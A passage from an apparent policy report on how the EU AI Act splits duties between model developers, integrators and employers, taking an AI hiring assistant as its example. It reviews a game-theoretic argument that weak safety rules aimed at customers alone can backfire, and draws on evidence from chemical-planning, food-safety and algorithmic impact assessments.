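Hacker and Holweg object that computation is a poor measure of danger. A firm could make a chatbot much more harmful by fine-tuning it on hate speech, which takes very little computation. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check of what could go wrong. A firm whose changes created a major risk would then become the model's provider, however little computation it had used. This would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it would give small firms more work and a less predictable rule.

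The weakness matters more for products outside the high-risk rules than for hiring, where the integrator must assess the finished assistant anyway once those rules apply. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses people for car insurance using a company's historical data and repeats past discrimination. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so a firm whose fine-tuning stayed below the threshold might not have to assess the chatbot under either set of rules, though other laws would still apply.

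It is also unclear who must update the model's documentation after a smaller change. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the guidelines imply that the original developer remains responsible, even though the Act does not require customers to tell the developer what they changed. The guidelines also leave unclear whether several small modifications are counted together. When a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's computers, the Commission says control of the weights may help determine which of them made the modification.

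A firm can even become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU, but another firm sells a product built on it there anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on someone else's model should also be treated as its provider.

### When an employer changes the product

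An employer that fine-tunes the hiring assistant on its own past decisions may become the provider of a high-risk system. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. An integrator that offers fine-tuning as a feature and describes it in the technical documentation could remain responsible for what the assistant learns from each employer's data. The integrator would then need to test the training method on several datasets, because results for one trained version do not describe the next.

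The rule also gives employers a reason to avoid fine-tuning. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that deployers may instead steer a model with prompts and argue that they have not substantially modified the system, even when the prompts have the same effect as fine-tuning.

Hacker and Holweg think an employer that uses a general chatbot for hiring becomes a provider, even if it screens only a few candidates and someone checks the results by hand. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 could change this. Under them, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system counts as high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. An employer that used such a chatbot for hiring would arguably not have changed its purpose, so it would remain a deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a disclaimer in the terms of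 service would not be enough to exclude high-risk uses if the supplier's other materials indicated that those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

### What the documents cover

Under the AI Act, the developer must give integrators documentation without waiting for them to ask, and must keep it up to date. The European Commission says this documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and selection of its data. This would help an integrator build the hiring assistant, but the Commission's list does not mention test results for particular uses, such as how the model responds to names in job applications.

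Integrators who use open models may receive less documentation, because open-source developers can be exempt from providing it. The exemption does not cover developers whose licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to buy a separate licence.

Sharma and Molamohammadi report that employers often get only high-level summaries of tools they are legally liable for. According to Punzi and colleagues, if the integrator cannot get technical details from the developer, the employer may struggle to oversee the tool, and the people being assessed bear the consequences.

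### When the model changes after the assessment

A developer can replace a model after the integrator has tested it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), EU law treats anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life cycle. An update could therefore introduce a new bias without legally creating a new model. The developer would have to update its documentation, but the integrator might notice the bias only by testing again.

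Sharma and Molamohammadi write that contracts rarely require a tool to remain equally fair after an update, and that employers cannot tell whether a change in results comes from the update or from a different group of applicants. Good records sometimes make it possible to tell. Suppose the assistant puts forward 45% of female applicants in March and 38% in April, after an update. The integrator can run the March applications through the April version. The update is the likely cause if the rate falls to about 38%, but if it stays near 45%, the applicants or the jobs probably changed.

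The comparison works only if someone has kept the March applications and recorded which version scored them. Data protection law may limit keeping the applications. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the version, the settings and any human override for every decision. An integrator could also run its matched applications through each new version before releasing it to employers. If the new version fails, the integrator needs to keep using the old one, but vendors might not retain old versions. An integrator running an open model has its own copy and can put off the change.

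### Whether small customers can negotiate

A contract could settle most of this. It could require notice before an update, access to the old version for several months, results from tests of the model's use in hiring, and a deadline for investigating reports of bias. It could also specify who pays for a correction.

Whether a customer can get such terms depends on its bargaining power. *AI Governance Roundtable #1* (Norhashim) summarises a discussion between representatives of industry, government and universities in Singapore. Banks were negotiating specific terms with developers because the law holds banks directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems. Other customers faced "take it or leave it" contracts because they had few developers to choose from, and some contracts supplied the product "as is". Laws on unfair contract terms limit how much risk a company can transfer like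 this. These are one group's views, not a survey of contracts, but a small integrator plausibly has little influence over a developer with thousands of customers.

Contracts can also add to the customer's duties. Orrick advises developers to require customers who modify a model to report their changes, allow audits and cover fines that result from the customer's breach. Some of this is reasonable, since the developer cannot document changes it does not know about. But a small integrator could have to give the developer detailed information about its product without any right to information about the model's next update.

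Standard terms could help firms that cannot afford to negotiate. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, though Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these will secure enough information and technical cooperation. A developer could refuse to use the terms, and a small integrator would then have little leverage beyond choosing another model.

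## How rules for deployers change what developers do

A small integrator that finds a bias in its hiring assistant may have no way to make the model's developer correct it. A law that puts the whole duty on the integrator could make this worse, because a developer that expects its customers to deal with a problem has less reason to do so itself. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this would happen. It concludes that a modest safety requirement on the integrator alone can leave the final product less safe than no requirement. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the study appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026.

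### How the game works

In the game, a developer makes a general-purpose model and a "domain specialist" adapts it for one market. In the hiring example, the specialist is the integrator and the employer is only the customer. The developer first decides how safe to make the model. The integrator then either makes it safer and sells the product, or drops it. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

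The full version also lets both companies invest in performance, but the argument is easier to follow with safety alone. The payoffs are then:

Developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Integrator's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

- β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches, and β₁ is the level of the finished product.
- r is the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in.
- δ is the developer's share of the revenue, and 1 − δ is the integrator's.
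- c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and for the integrator.

Each company's cost rises with the square of what it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is 0.5. (The units have no real-world meaning.) Each extra unit of safety earns the integrator 0.5, so it adds safety until adding more would cost more than it earns, which happens at 0.25. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

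### A rule for the integrator alone

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.45, below its current 0.5, and puts this duty only on the integrator. If the developer invests nothing, the integrator has to supply all 0.45 itself. That costs it 0.2025 and earns it 0.225, leaving a payoff of 0.0225. The integrator still does this, because dropping the product would earn it nothing. The developer receives 0.225 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it had before, so it stops investing. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

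Without the rule, the developer could not have done this. If it had invested nothing, the integrator would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The rule requires the integrator to make up the difference.

In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue by withdrawing than it would save.

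### Rules for both companies

If the developer must reach 0.5 and the integrator must bring the product to 1, each company adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Final safety doubles and both payoffs rise to 0.25. The table compares this with other rules, keeping the revenue split fixed at one half throughout:

| Rule | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
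|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Integrator must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and integrator 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Integrator must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |

Companies can gain from a rule that only takes options away because, without it, they invest less in safety than would suit them jointly. Each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but keeps only half of the revenue. They could promise each other to invest 0.5 each, but the integrator moves last. Once the developer had invested its 0.5, the integrator would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 for keeping its promise. The developer can foresee this, so it won't invest the extra amount. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would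 both gain by cooperating but each does better by defecting. The rule solves the problem by making both promises binding.

Floors of 0.75 and 1.5 would remove this benefit, leaving each company with 0.1875, the same as without any rule. Floors above 1 and 2 would make the product unprofitable for both.

A floor of 1 on the integrator alone produces the same safety as the shared rule. But the developer contributes only 0.29, just enough to stop the integrator from giving up, and the integrator spends all its revenue on the rest. The developer earns 0.41, more than under any other rule in the table. If real markets work like this, developers have a financial reason to argue that their customers should carry the duties.

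### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that the effect does not depend on these particular numbers. Their theorem covers games with quadratic costs, like those above, in which the companies share the revenue and would both invest in safety and performance without any rule. In every such game, some floor on the integrator alone, set just below the safety the market would have reached, makes the product less safe. (The 2025 text of the theorem sets the floor just below the developer's own level, β₀. In the example, a floor just below 0.25 would change nothing, so the theorem presumably means the final level, β₁.)

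The condition that both companies invest in both qualities rules out cases where work on safety makes performance much more expensive. A second theorem shows that floors slightly above what each company would otherwise do can raise both companies' payoffs. It also excludes cases where safety and performance strongly support each other, because the market may then already encourage enough joint investment for the companies' own purposes.

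In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the effect to that of a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. A supplier that knows every restaurant will inspect its goods can relax its own quality control. If suppliers cut back by more than the restaurants add, the meals can be less safe even though the restaurants do more work.

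The headline of Yildirim's article is broader than the result. By "weak", Laufer means a floor at or below the level the companies would have reached without regulation. A floor above that level cannot backfire by this definition, and neither can one that applies only to the developer. But adding a token duty for the developer does not stop a weak floor from backfiring. If the integrator must reach 0.45 and the developer only 0.1, the developer invests 0.1 and earns 0.215, and final safety still falls to 0.45.

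Rules can also backfire when the companies negotiate how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of the game, assuming the companies agree on a split after hearing about the rule but before investing. They tried three ways of choosing the split, such as maximising the companies' total payoff, and found rules that backfired under each. But the damage can be small. With a floor of 0.49 in the example, companies that maximise their total payoff would give the developer about 88% of the revenue, and final safety would fall only from 0.5 to 0.49.

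### Do customers pay for safety?

The game assumes that a safer product earns more. Arbel (2026) gives a well-known counterexample in *Catalytic Regulation*. In 1956, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 as part of a safety campaign, but the campaign gave it no advantage over its competitors.

Hiring software fits the assumption poorly, because the employer pays for the product while the applicant suffers the harm. An employer may pay more for a tool that is less likely to get it sued, but probably less than the harm to applicants would justify. If customers paid nothing for safety, companies in the game would not invest in it, so a rule could not reduce their investment. A safety rule is therefore most likely to backfire where the market already works fairly well, which is also where it is least needed.

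The result also depends on the developer's share of the revenue. If the developer received 10% instead of half, it would invest only 0.05 without a rule. Only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 would then reduce final safety, and they could reduce it by at most 5%. This may roughly describe the case of an integrator whose model costs little compared with what employers pay for the finished assistant.

### Can the integrator replace what the developer leaves out?

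In the game, safety is a single quantity, and the integrator can always make up whatever the developer leaves out. This is partly realistic for the name effect, since an integrator can delete names or switch models. But it may be unable to correct a fault in the training data, however much it spends. If so, a developer that left the fault in place would have no customers who could meet the floor, so it could not profit by leaving the work to them. The game's prediction applies best to faults that an integrator can repair and would rather repair than drop the product, even if the repair is expensive.

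Representing safety as a single number also hides substitution between types of safety. An integrator might meet a minimum standard for selection rates while the developer spends less on preventing data leaks, which the rule does not measure. The game does not allow the integrator to make the model less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that fine-tuning for performance can reduce safety.

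### What if the penalties are uncertain?

Laufer and colleagues assume that penalties are strict enough to make companies comply. New York City enforced its bias audit law much less strictly than that. If customers can safely ignore their legal duties, a developer has less reason to rely on them to carry those duties out.

The effect can persist even when penalties are weak. Suppose the floor is 0.45 but the regulator rarely checks, so the integrator's expected penalty for breaking the rule is only 0.01. If the developer invested nothing, the integrator would ignore the rule, stop at a safety of 0.25 and keep 0.0525 after the expected penalty. The developer would earn only 0.125. It does better by investing 0.1, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for the integrator, and final safety again falls to 0.45.

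This calculation requires the developer to know the integrator's costs and the likely penalty exactly. A real developer with hundreds of customers would not know which of them intended to comply, and could lose revenue by guessing wrong.

### Many customers and competing firms

The law may regulate only some of a general-purpose model's uses. If regulated hiring products brought in 1% of a developer's revenue and its other customers valued safety equally, the developer in this game would reduce its investment by about 1% at most. That seems too little to worry about, although the cut would affect every product built on the model, including those that no rule covers. The effect would be larger if one law covered most of the developer's customers. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, three specialists have to meet the same floor, and all three products become less safe.

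They leave competition between specialists to later work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Only the firms bear the cost of such accidents. The developer first invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety training to add and compete for customers.

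In Tsoy's game-theoretic model, a minimum safety standard for the firms never makes their products less safe. A standard below the level they would have reached anyway changes nothing, and a higher one leads the developer to invest at least as much as before. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the simplified costs in their model and to its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

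How the developer earns money seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the developer receives a share of the final revenue, so once a rule fixes the safety of the finished product, extra safety work earns it nothing more. In Tsoy's game, a safer model saves the firms some of the work of meeting the minimum safety level, so they will pay a higher fee for it. Neither arrangement fits a small integrator that has to accept the developer's standard price and terms. It could still choose a safer model from another developer, but both analyses mainly consider a market with only one developer.

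Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the whole industry. A safer model benefits every firm, but each negotiates with the developer separately, so the developer does not receive the full value of its work. Regulators could require a minimum level of safety from the developer or subsidise its investment. Tsoy warns that very strict rules could make firms stop using the model or drive the developer out of the market.

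The economics of accident law offers another reason to give developers duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the economist Steven Shavell's argument that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. The paper applies this to a case in which the person who approves an AI agent's final action may be liable for it, but the designer of the component that caused the error is not. The argument predicts that the designer will invest too little, but not that a rule for the other party would make matters worse.

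### A duty to assess is not a safety floor

The rules in these games require a product to reach a set level of safety. Process duties such as impact assessments do not require this, so the results apply to them only to a limited extent.

A rule for integrators can backfire only if the developer can count on them to make up for the work it cuts. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act lets the integrator choose its own thresholds, so if the developer cut back, the integrator might lower them instead of doing more work, and the developer would then lose revenue. A precise legal limit, such as a maximum gap between groups' selection rates, would be much closer to the floor in the game. Lawmakers who set such a limit for integrators should therefore also consider what they require of developers.

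An assessment that produces only paperwork would just be an extra cost. If it cost the integrator 0.05 in the example without any rule, the integrator's payoff would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1375, but neither company would have a reason to change how much safety it adds.

A good assessment could have the opposite effect from the one Laufer and colleagues predict. In their game, everyone already knows how safe the model is, whereas the purpose of an assessment is to find out. An integrator that discovers a bias may switch to another model, and a developer that expects its customers to test for bias has a reason to correct any bias first.

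The same distinction matters for developers, because EU law requires most developers of general-purpose models to document them, which is not the same as making them safer. A law can therefore impose duties on both the developer and the deployer without setting the shared minimum safety standards that raise safety in the game.

### Is there evidence from real companies?

No study seems to have measured whether developers reduce their safety work when a law regulates their customers. Yildirim writes that developers "tend to cut corners" in this situation, but this is a prediction of the game, not an observation. Laufer and colleagues consider it prohibitive to test each regulatory option empirically, and Laufer's article notes that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

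The closest evidence is about how companies in the supply chain see their responsibilities. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews work by Cobbe and colleagues on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can no longer see the rest of the chain, often just past the firms it has contracts with. It also cites Widder and Nafus, who found that guidelines for responsible AI often assume central control and don't match what engineers in these supply chains do. Both findings make it plausible that no company takes on some of the safety work, but neither shows that a rule for one company caused another to do less.

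Gao and colleagues found bias against Black names in a 2023 model, but it did not appear in later models. By this one measure, bias did not grow after New York City began enforcing its audit duty for employers. This is very weak evidence against the idea that rules for deployers lead developers to let bias grow, because the city's law sets no minimum impact ratio and affects a tiny part of any developer's business, and developers had many other reasons to change their models.

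The EU's high-risk duties offer a better opportunity, because they will not apply to integrators until December 2027. Researchers could record now how thoroughly developers test their models for use in hiring, and do so again in 2028. They could compare any change with the change in testing for uses outside the high-risk list, such as car insurance. They could also count the suppliers that rule out high-risk uses, since Gardhouse and colleagues note that these suppliers owe their customers no help. An increase would suggest that suppliers were leaving the work to their customers, although some might just want to avoid risky markets.

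## Whether assessments change decisions and reduce harm

Researchers cannot yet study what the EU's high-risk duties achieve, but US regulators have imposed similar duties on other industries since about 1990. In some of those industries, researchers can count the harm itself, such as cases of food poisoning, or something close to it, such as pounds of toxic chemicals. The results are better than one would expect from the critics' arguments, but the plants that achieved them had advantages that an employer using an AI hiring assistant bought from a vendor lacks.

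### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a 1989 Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. In the early 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, campaigners seemed likely to win a state ban on a broad range of chemicals, and industry negotiated the milder law to avoid it. The law requires each plant to analyse how toxic chemicals move through it, write a plan to use less of them and report on its planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the plant does not have to follow it.

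Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether state laws that require companies to make plans, but not to follow them, reduce releases of toxic chemicals. If companies treat assessments as paperwork, these laws should have no effect. Fourteen US states had adopted such laws and the rest had not, so Bennear compared how releases changed with and without them, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

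The comparison matters because many plants would have reduced their releases anyway. Suppose a plant in a state with a planning law cut its releases from 200,000 pounds a year to 110,000, while a similar plant in a state without one went from 200,000 to 150,000. Judging by the second plant, the first would have cut 50,000 pounds without the law, so the law accounts for only 40,000 pounds of its 90,000-pound reduction.

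Bennear found that plants with a planning duty reduced their total releases by more than other plants did. At a Harvard conference summarised in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, she put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. Plants with the duty were also more likely to change their processes so that they created less waste.

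This is good evidence that a process duty can change what companies do. But pounds of chemicals measure pollution rather than illness, and a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent carcinogen. The states that passed these laws may also have had stronger environmental movements, as Massachusetts did, and local pressure could have led some plants to cut back without a law.

The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that studies its chemicals carefully may discover releases it had missed and report more than before, which would make the comparison understate the benefit of planning. A plant that wanted to look good could underreport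 its releases, which would overstate the benefit.

The gains might fade or grow once plants have made the cheap changes. Several participants at the Harvard conference expected the largest effects to come late, when a company next designs a product line or production process, because lessons from planning take time to reach its engineers.

### Plans or committed managers?

Companies that plan carefully may simply be the ones whose managers care about reducing harm. Robert Kagan told the conference about a study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which sorted managers into five types, from "true believers" to "environmental laggards". The mills with more committed managers had better environmental results. A law can require a plan but not commitment, so if commitment alone explains the better results, forcing a reluctant company to write an assessment won't improve them.

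Bennear's results count against the strongest version of this argument because the state laws applied to plants run by reluctant companies as well as willing ones. Voluntary programmes provide much weaker evidence because willing companies are the most likely to join.

One such programme also shows that before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the metal-finishing industry launched a scheme to encourage better environmental management. The firms that joined, about 300 in all, had reduced their environmental impact since the baseline year of 1992. But Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements came before the scheme began, and concluded that its effect was limited at best.

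A researcher could easily make the same mistake with hiring tools. Gao and colleagues found a name effect in a 2023 model, but it had disappeared or reversed in later models. A researcher who used the 2023 model as a baseline could attribute that improvement to the EU's high-risk duties, even though it came years before those duties applied.

Other studies at the conference had mixed results. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities and compared those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system with those that had none. The first group reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks, but not in other areas. These results were self-reported, and managers who have just set up a system because a customer insisted have some reason to say it worked.

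A government clean-up project set water quality goals for the Charles River in Boston, and the water quality then improved significantly. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued that much of the improvement came from the inspections and enforcement that followed the goals.

Coglianese and Nash conclude that requiring companies to plan can improve environmental performance, but not reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. Many participants believed that the biggest improvements need large investments, and doubted that planning alone would lead companies to make them. In the hiring example, an assessment might persuade an integrator to delete names, which is cheap, but is less likely to persuade a developer to retrain a model.

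Planning also takes time and money. One participant estimated that the paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents took managers close to 100,000 hours a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

### Hazard plans for juice and oysters

Food safety offers a more direct measure of harm, because health authorities count illnesses. After contaminated apple juice caused a large outbreak in 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided to require juice producers to write hazard plans like those already required of meat plants. According to Food Safety Magazine, the agency completed the rule in January 2001 and phased it in over three years, starting with the larger companies.

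Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. Like Bennear, they compared the change with what happened where the rule did not apply, to avoid crediting the rule with every fall in illness.

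The juice rule, however, combined a duty to plan with a measurable minimum standard. Food Safety Magazine reports that the FDA's scientific advisers recommended combining the hazard plans with a "5-log" reduction in bacteria, which means leaving at most one in every 100,000 alive. The final rule includes that standard. The fall in illness is therefore evidence for the combination, and we can't tell how much the plan would have achieved alone. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a plan but sets no comparable minimum.

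The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a free-market research centre, argues that the FDA's rule requiring hazard plans for seafood did not work for products that people eat raw. A juice producer can heat its juice to kill bacteria, but a company that sells raw oysters has no equivalent step. Illnesses from oysters in the United States had nearly doubled by 2011, despite the rule.

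The doubling alone doesn't prove that the rule failed, because illnesses might have risen even more without it, or doctors might have started reporting more cases. But the explanation makes sense and also fits the hiring example. An employer that finds bias in a hiring assistant can stop using it, just as a restaurant can stop serving oysters, but the employer usually has no step where it can remove the bias and keep the product.

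### Why environmental and privacy assessments are harder to judge

Environmental and privacy assessments resemble AI impact assessments more than a juice producer's hazard plan does, but their effects are harder to isolate. Bennear could compare states with and without a law, but there is no obvious comparison group for these assessments. The National Environmental Policy Act covered the whole United States from 1970, and the EU's duty to assess data protection risks took effect across the EU in 2018.

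Researchers can fairly easily find out whether organisations do these assessments, but finding out what the assessments change is much harder. Suppose a road builder moves a planned route away from a wetland while writing the assessment. If the published document describes only the new route, the assessment will seem to have changed nothing. Alternatively, the builder might have moved the road to save money and credited the assessment. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need the earlier drafts and the reasons for each change.

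Privacy assessments are even harder to study because EU law does not require organisations to publish them. If a hospital stopped recording patients' religion after an assessment, an outsider would probably never know. Even a researcher who saw the file would have to estimate how many people the change protected, and from what. A survey showing that 90% of hospitals had completed their assessments would therefore be weak evidence that patients' data were safer.

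### San José's street cameras

San José, California, is one of the few places where outsiders can follow an AI assessment and the decision that followed. In July 2023 the city council told staff to evaluate whether software that detects objects in images could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one district, and companies used the images to train their software. The software looked for potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes, but also for tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

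In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe the assessment they and their colleagues at the research institute Data & Society carried out with the city's digital privacy office. They asked community organisations about the pilot. Many residents feared the city would use the software to punish homeless people rather than help them find housing, and wanted to know what it was for. Some also questioned whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which no change to the software could fix.

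While the assessment was under way, the Guardian ran a front-page story calling the pilot the first of its kind in the country. A local campaign group called it dystopian. City staff then said they would reassess the pilot, and the city stopped looking for tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

Young and Kneese mostly credit the newspaper article for making the city act. The article covered many of the concerns residents had already expressed in the assessment but attracted far more public attention. Their judgement is more believable because they had a reason to credit their own work instead.

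The assessment probably still influenced what the city did next. Residents had named road safety as a priority during the sessions, so when the city needed a less controversial purpose, it already had one that people wanted. The city had also planned to consider residents' views before using the technology more widely. Without press coverage, it might still have dropped the tents eventually, or it might have read the findings and carried on. We can't tell which from this case, because the city had both an assessment and a scandal.

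The case is an encouraging example of a deployer having control, because San José could choose what the software looked for. Dropping tents from a list of objects is much simpler than removing a bias that affects every score a language model gives. But the cameras would still photograph any tents they passed, so the protection depends on the city keeping to its decision.

Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, hold some sessions in public and work with journalists. This would give organisations more reason to act on the findings, which is the fourth of the five conditions. Young and Kneese acknowledge that it could also make organisations less willing to let assessors in. Staff in San José were more optimistic, concluding that an assessment can help a city avoid a scandal by revealing objections early. Officials who believed this would have a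 self-interested reason to do assessments well.

### 107 assessments at a streaming company

Private companies rarely let outsiders see their impact assessments in much detail, but Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, analysed 107 assessments at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight of the people involved. The company had introduced central requirements for its algorithms in 2021. Product teams answered more than two dozen questions about each system, with help from specially trained colleagues.

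The teams found plausible problems. One feature compiled an artist's work automatically, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Recommendations could be worse in new markets, where the company had little data. A fraud detection system could cut off genuine subscribers.

Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments also helped teams improve recommendations and search, add safety mechanisms and cut their use of personal data further than privacy rules alone required. This is evidence against the claim that assessments produce only paperwork, at least in a company that wants them to work. But there was no comparison group, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway.

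Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of an assessment was not always visible. Teams said they lacked adequate metrics for harm, baselines to compare results with, and thresholds for action. A team worried that its recommendations neglect new artists, for example, could measure the share of plays that go to artists with fewer than 1,000 listeners. If the share is 4% after a fix, the team still needs to know whether it was 3% or 5% before. And unless someone has decided what share is too low, a team with other deadlines can see the result and not act on it.

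Many teams had too little time and too few engineers to run the recommended tests, and found it hard to put this work ahead of other deadlines and commitments. Appeals to do "the right thing" did not always motivate people, who responded better to specific tasks and recognition. Ashar and colleagues suggest including the work in performance reviews.

The supply chain problem also arose inside the company. One team's system often used the output of another's, and the team at the end of the chain struggled to get earlier teams to treat its problems as urgent, even though they all had the same employer and ultimately the same bosses. An integrator that wants help from a model developer doesn't have those advantages.

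### Knowing whether a fix worked

Other companies face the same difficulty. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes* summarises a report by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, whose research involved more than 60 companies. The companies generally follow four steps: deciding to start an assessment, gathering information about the model and the system, weighing the risks and benefits, and choosing and testing ways to reduce the risks. They often repeat these steps over a system's life.

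The second step often goes badly when another company built the model. Developers may withhold information to protect trade secrets or be unable to explain how the model works, and the model cards some provide are inconsistent. The last step is difficult even with good information, because companies measure risk subjectively, have no standard methods, and find that systems face different conditions in use than in tests.

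An impact assessment can describe human oversight well even if the oversight doesn't work. Suppose an employer requires recruiters to review every ranking a hiring tool gives an applicant, and they change 2% of them. The tool may rank applicants well, with careful recruiters correcting its few mistakes, or the recruiters may be approving almost everything without reading it. The employer could find out by adding 20 fictitious applications and deliberately ranking them too low. If recruiters raised only three of them, the oversight would not be working.

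Some companies also apply one assessment to several similar uses, although it is unclear how similar the uses must be. This saves work, but an employer could assess its hiring assistant for sales jobs and then rely on the result when hiring nurses. Business units sometimes resist restrictions that risk managers recommend, and senior managers then have to decide. The companies may be unusually conscientious, since they were willing to discuss their practices, so typical companies probably find this work harder.

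Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) note in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* that designers of assessment templates rarely publish evaluations of them, so there is little evidence that the templates work. They developed their own template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, then filled it in for a real AI meeting assistant. Eight practitioners and five experts judged the completed report more complete than one in the usual format.

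That is a useful improvement, but the participants were judging a document and did not measure whether the meeting assistant became safer. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students played roles in a company and the design of the template they used influenced how they saw the risks and whom they held responsible. A form that asks only what the employer will do might therefore lead people to overlook the developer.

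### Harm before and after an AI duty

Most AI assessment duties are too new for anyone to measure their effect on harm. The EU's have not started, Colorado's never applied, and California's deadline for existing systems is still a year away. New York City's audit duty is older, but it is hard to compare employers that complied with those that did not because it is hard to tell which employers the duty covers.

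A good study of the EU's duties must start before they apply. Researchers could run the same matched applications through hiring products sold in the EU and others sold only in countries without such duties, then repeat the test in 2029. If the gap between demographic groups shrank more in the EU products, researchers could attribute some of that improvement to the duties. Both sets of products should use a similar mix of language models at the start, because otherwise a developer's update could look like an effect of the law.

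The study should also include human recruiters. Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators should compare an AI tool's mistakes with those of the people it replaces. A tool with a gap of two percentage points could still reduce discrimination if the recruiters it replaced had a gap of five. In that case, an employer that dropped the tool after an assessment would make its hiring less fair.

### What chemical plants have that employers lack

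Successful hazard plans dealt with measurable harms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based AI laws rest on assumptions that suit fairly closed systems. These are that people can list the possible harms in advance, that causes are stable enough to predict, and that the rules do not fundamentally change how the system behaves. The last assumption can fail in hiring, because recruiters who know a tool has been assessed may trust its ranking more and read fewer applications themselves.

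Gao and colleagues measured the name effect precisely, so the argument goes too far if it means that AI harms can't be measured at all. But no common unit covers everything a general-purpose model can get wrong, the way pounds cover all of a chemical plant's releases.

The other large difference is that a chemical plant controls its own process, which usually stays the same until the plant changes it. A hiring assistant can change without the employer doing anything, so the employer's assessment could be outdated within weeks even if it did everything a chemical plant does.

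Bennear could do the study only because there were data on thousands of plants. Since the late 1980s, US manufacturers have had to report their toxic releases publicly every year. These reports also gave companies a reason to act. Some managers were shocked to learn from the first reports that their companies were among the country's largest polluters, and they set goals and began monitoring.

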